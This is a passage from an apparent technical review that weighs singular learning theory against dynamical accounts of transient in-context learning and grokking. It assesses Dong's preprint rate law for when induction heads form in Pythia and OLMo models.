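The gap between the ideal predictors shrinks much less than that. About four examples are usually enough to identify one of 128 tasks, half as many as ridge needs, so dMMSE keeps most of its advantage. Counting steps differently doesn't help much either, since $n/\log n$ still has to grow more than threefold even if a hundred steps count as one sample.

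Either the LLC estimates above 32 tasks are too low, or the rule does not describe the timing. The check is also limited because the closest approach marks only the beginning of the switch, and there is only one run for each number of tasks.

The rule has done no better in other cases. It needed an added constant to match the autoencoder's posterior, and Lakkapragada found that free energy differences predicted grokking times only weakly.

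Dynamical theories have one good numerical result, Nguyen and Reddy's prediction of how the threshold for in-context learning depends on context length. The prediction covers whether in-context learning appears, but not when it fades.

### Which solution is favoured and which is reached

Many of these conflicts disappear if the two explanations explain different things. The tradeoff between loss and complexity would determine which solution is favoured, and the dynamics would determine whether and when the network reaches it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* already treats grokking this way, and the division also fits the image transformers, where ICL forms sooner and CIWL has the lower loss.

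The division also makes the loss–complexity account easier to defend against contrary evidence. A network that stays in the wrong solution can be explained by saying that the right one is slow to form, and a network that visits a solution that was never favoured can be explained by saying that this solution forms quickly. The account remains informative only if it still rules out some outcomes.

It does still rule out some things, provided that researchers know the losses and LLCs in advance:

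- **Direction.** Researchers could prepare one network in each of two solutions and train both under the same conditions. The network in the less favoured solution may move to the other or stay where it is, but the reverse move should not happen. The experiment says something about complexity only if the favoured solution has the higher loss. Otherwise a preference for low loss predicts the same result.
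- **Noise.** A higher learning rate or a smaller batch should move a network from an accurate, complex solution back to a simpler, less accurate one. Gradient descent without noise would never do this. Lower learning rates did bring some of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks closer to full memorisation, which is consistent, but nobody in these studies drove a network back to a general solution in this way.

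The combined position is consistent with more cases, but the best evidence for the original account no longer tests it. That evidence came from regression, where the estimated LLC of dMMSE overtook that of ridge at about the number of tasks where transience begins. The original account required this crossing because it held that a network visits only solutions that are favoured at some stage. If a fast solution can appear without ever being favoured, as memorisation does in modular arithmetic, ridge could be transient on either side of the crossing.

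### Equilibrium and rates in *The Kinetics of Training*

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, makes the same division explicit. Dong, an independent researcher, compares singular learning theory to a metallurgist's phase diagram, which shows which form of an alloy is stable but not how long the alloy takes to change. In the preprint's words, "a free energy is not a rate". Its proposed rate law for the formation of a circuit is

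$$J = N\,\nu\,\sigma(c)\,e^{-\beta K} - D$$

- $N$ is the number of available sites, such as attention heads that have not yet settled into a role.
- $\nu$ is how often training "attempts" to form the circuit.
- $\sigma(c)$ is the drive. It is zero until the share $c$ of relevant training data passes a minimum, and grows after that.
- $K$ is the number of missing parts that must fall into place together, and $\beta$ is the cost of each.
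- $D$ is the rate at which training destroys the circuit or its beginnings.

The exponential comes from multiplying probabilities. If each part succeeds with probability $e^{-\beta}$ in any attempt, and having only some of the parts brings no benefit, all $K$ succeed together with probability $e^{-\beta K}$. For Pythia, Dong fits a $\beta$ of about 0.23, so each extra part slows formation by about a fifth. In a toy task where partial success really brings no benefit, each extra part slows formation at least elevenfold.

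To turn this probability into a rate for gradient descent, Dong assumes mixing, which means that before the circuit forms, training moves around its current region of parameter space enough that its position no longer depends on how it got there. Dong says nobody has proved this for transformers. If mixing holds, the wait for the circuit should be memoryless, meaning that the chance of success in the next step doesn't depend on how long training has already lasted, but a memoryless wait wouldn't prove mixing. In small transformers, the waits were nearly identical from run to run for easy circuits and close to memoryless for the hardest ones.

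#### Predicting when induction heads appear

An induction head needs a previous-token head, so the main test on public models uses the step at which the previous-token head appears to predict when induction will appear. In five Pythia models, induction appeared at 1.241 times that step. Dong applied this ratio unchanged to six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. In OLMo-1B, which has a different architecture and training data, the ratio was 1.244.

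The regularity is weaker evidence for the rate law than it looks. Five of the six new models were Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the same data, and the test covers only induction. Any orderly process in which the second head takes about a quarter longer than the first would also produce a constant ratio.

The accuracy is hard for the theory to explain, because a memoryless wait has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so single runs should vary by far more than 5%. Dong suggests that both heads share a common pace, which cancels out in the ratio. That would remove differences in speed between models but not the randomness of the waits. Dong's direct measurements, which cover two to four parts, also fit a power law or a straight line about as well as an exponential.

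A second test removed single heads from Pythia models soon after an ability had appeared. In all 32 informative combinations of model, checkpoint and ability, the score fell by more than it would if each part contributed equally. A median of 17% of the score remained, whereas equal contributions would have left 50–83%. But Dong counts a head as a part only if removing it destroys the ability, so this way of selecting heads largely guarantees the result.

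#### Training for too long on other data

The intervention experiments are more informative. Dong took copies of Pythia-70M that had not acquired induction and trained them further on ordinary text mixed with passages of repeated tokens. Induction appeared in none of the 12 runs where these passages made up 26% of the data or less, but in four of the five runs at 28%. Larger batches didn't help below the minimum share, so acquiring induction depends on the share of such data rather than the amount.

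Introducing the repeated passages later also slowed or prevented the learning of induction. With the passages present from the start, induction took about 506 steps. After 600 steps of plain text it took 1,108, and after 3,600 it did not appear in another 4,400 steps. The validation loss fell normally throughout the delay. Resetting only the weights that compute queries and keys restored the ability to learn induction in all six runs, while resetting the value and output weights restored it in none. OLMo-1B behaved similarly in a few runs. Two learned induction after about 247 steps, two with a delayed start took 471 and 799 steps, and two without the repeated passages never learned it.

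Carroll and colleagues suggested that the regression networks that never move on from ridge regression might lose their ability to change. Dong shows that a language model can lose the ability to form a particular circuit while its loss still looks normal. Resetting the query and key weights of a few heads in one of these regression networks would test whether the same thing happens there.

Dong also reports failures. In one toy task, the network had to add $K$ earlier tokens, but when $K$ was three or more, it learned a shortcut that used only two because that was quicker. The shortcut gave wrong answers at some positions. Dong withdraws the estimate of cost per part from this task, but the preprint still cites the figure elsewhere as support for the law. A prediction about how fast a network runs out of free heads also failed. Many experiments have only two to six runs, and no independent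 replication or assessment appears to have been published.

#### Two halves that do not meet

Even if the rate law is right, it gives the loss–complexity account little support, because neither the LLC nor free energy appears in it. The barrier depends on the number of missing parts, and the drive depends on the data. The LessWrong post *Crystals in NNs Technical Companion Piece* explains that in the standard theory of crystal formation, the barrier depends partly on how strongly the new state is favoured. A similar dependence in neural networks would connect free energy to the timing of transitions. The post also claims that transitions in singular learning theory follow this kind of barrier law exactly, but Lakkapragada's weak correlations give no reason to think that free energy differences alone set the timing.

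Dong's results also undermine the equilibrium half. A tempered posterior describes which solutions training favours only if the noise in training acts like a temperature, equally strong in every direction and independent of the current weights. Dong tested six sources and settings, including batch noise, learning rate and weight decay, and none met this requirement. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* reaches its tempered posterior only under conditions that limit how the noise varies. Where those conditions fail, it is unclear what "favoured" means beyond having a lower loss.

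The rate law is also limited to how one circuit forms and how it decays when its data disappear. In one toy network, for example, a finished circuit dissolved within 200 steps once the relevant examples were gone. The law does not cover the case that most needs explaining, in which a structure fades while the data stay the same. This happens to ICL on images and ridge regression because another solution grows during training and takes over, and the law has no term for that competing solution.
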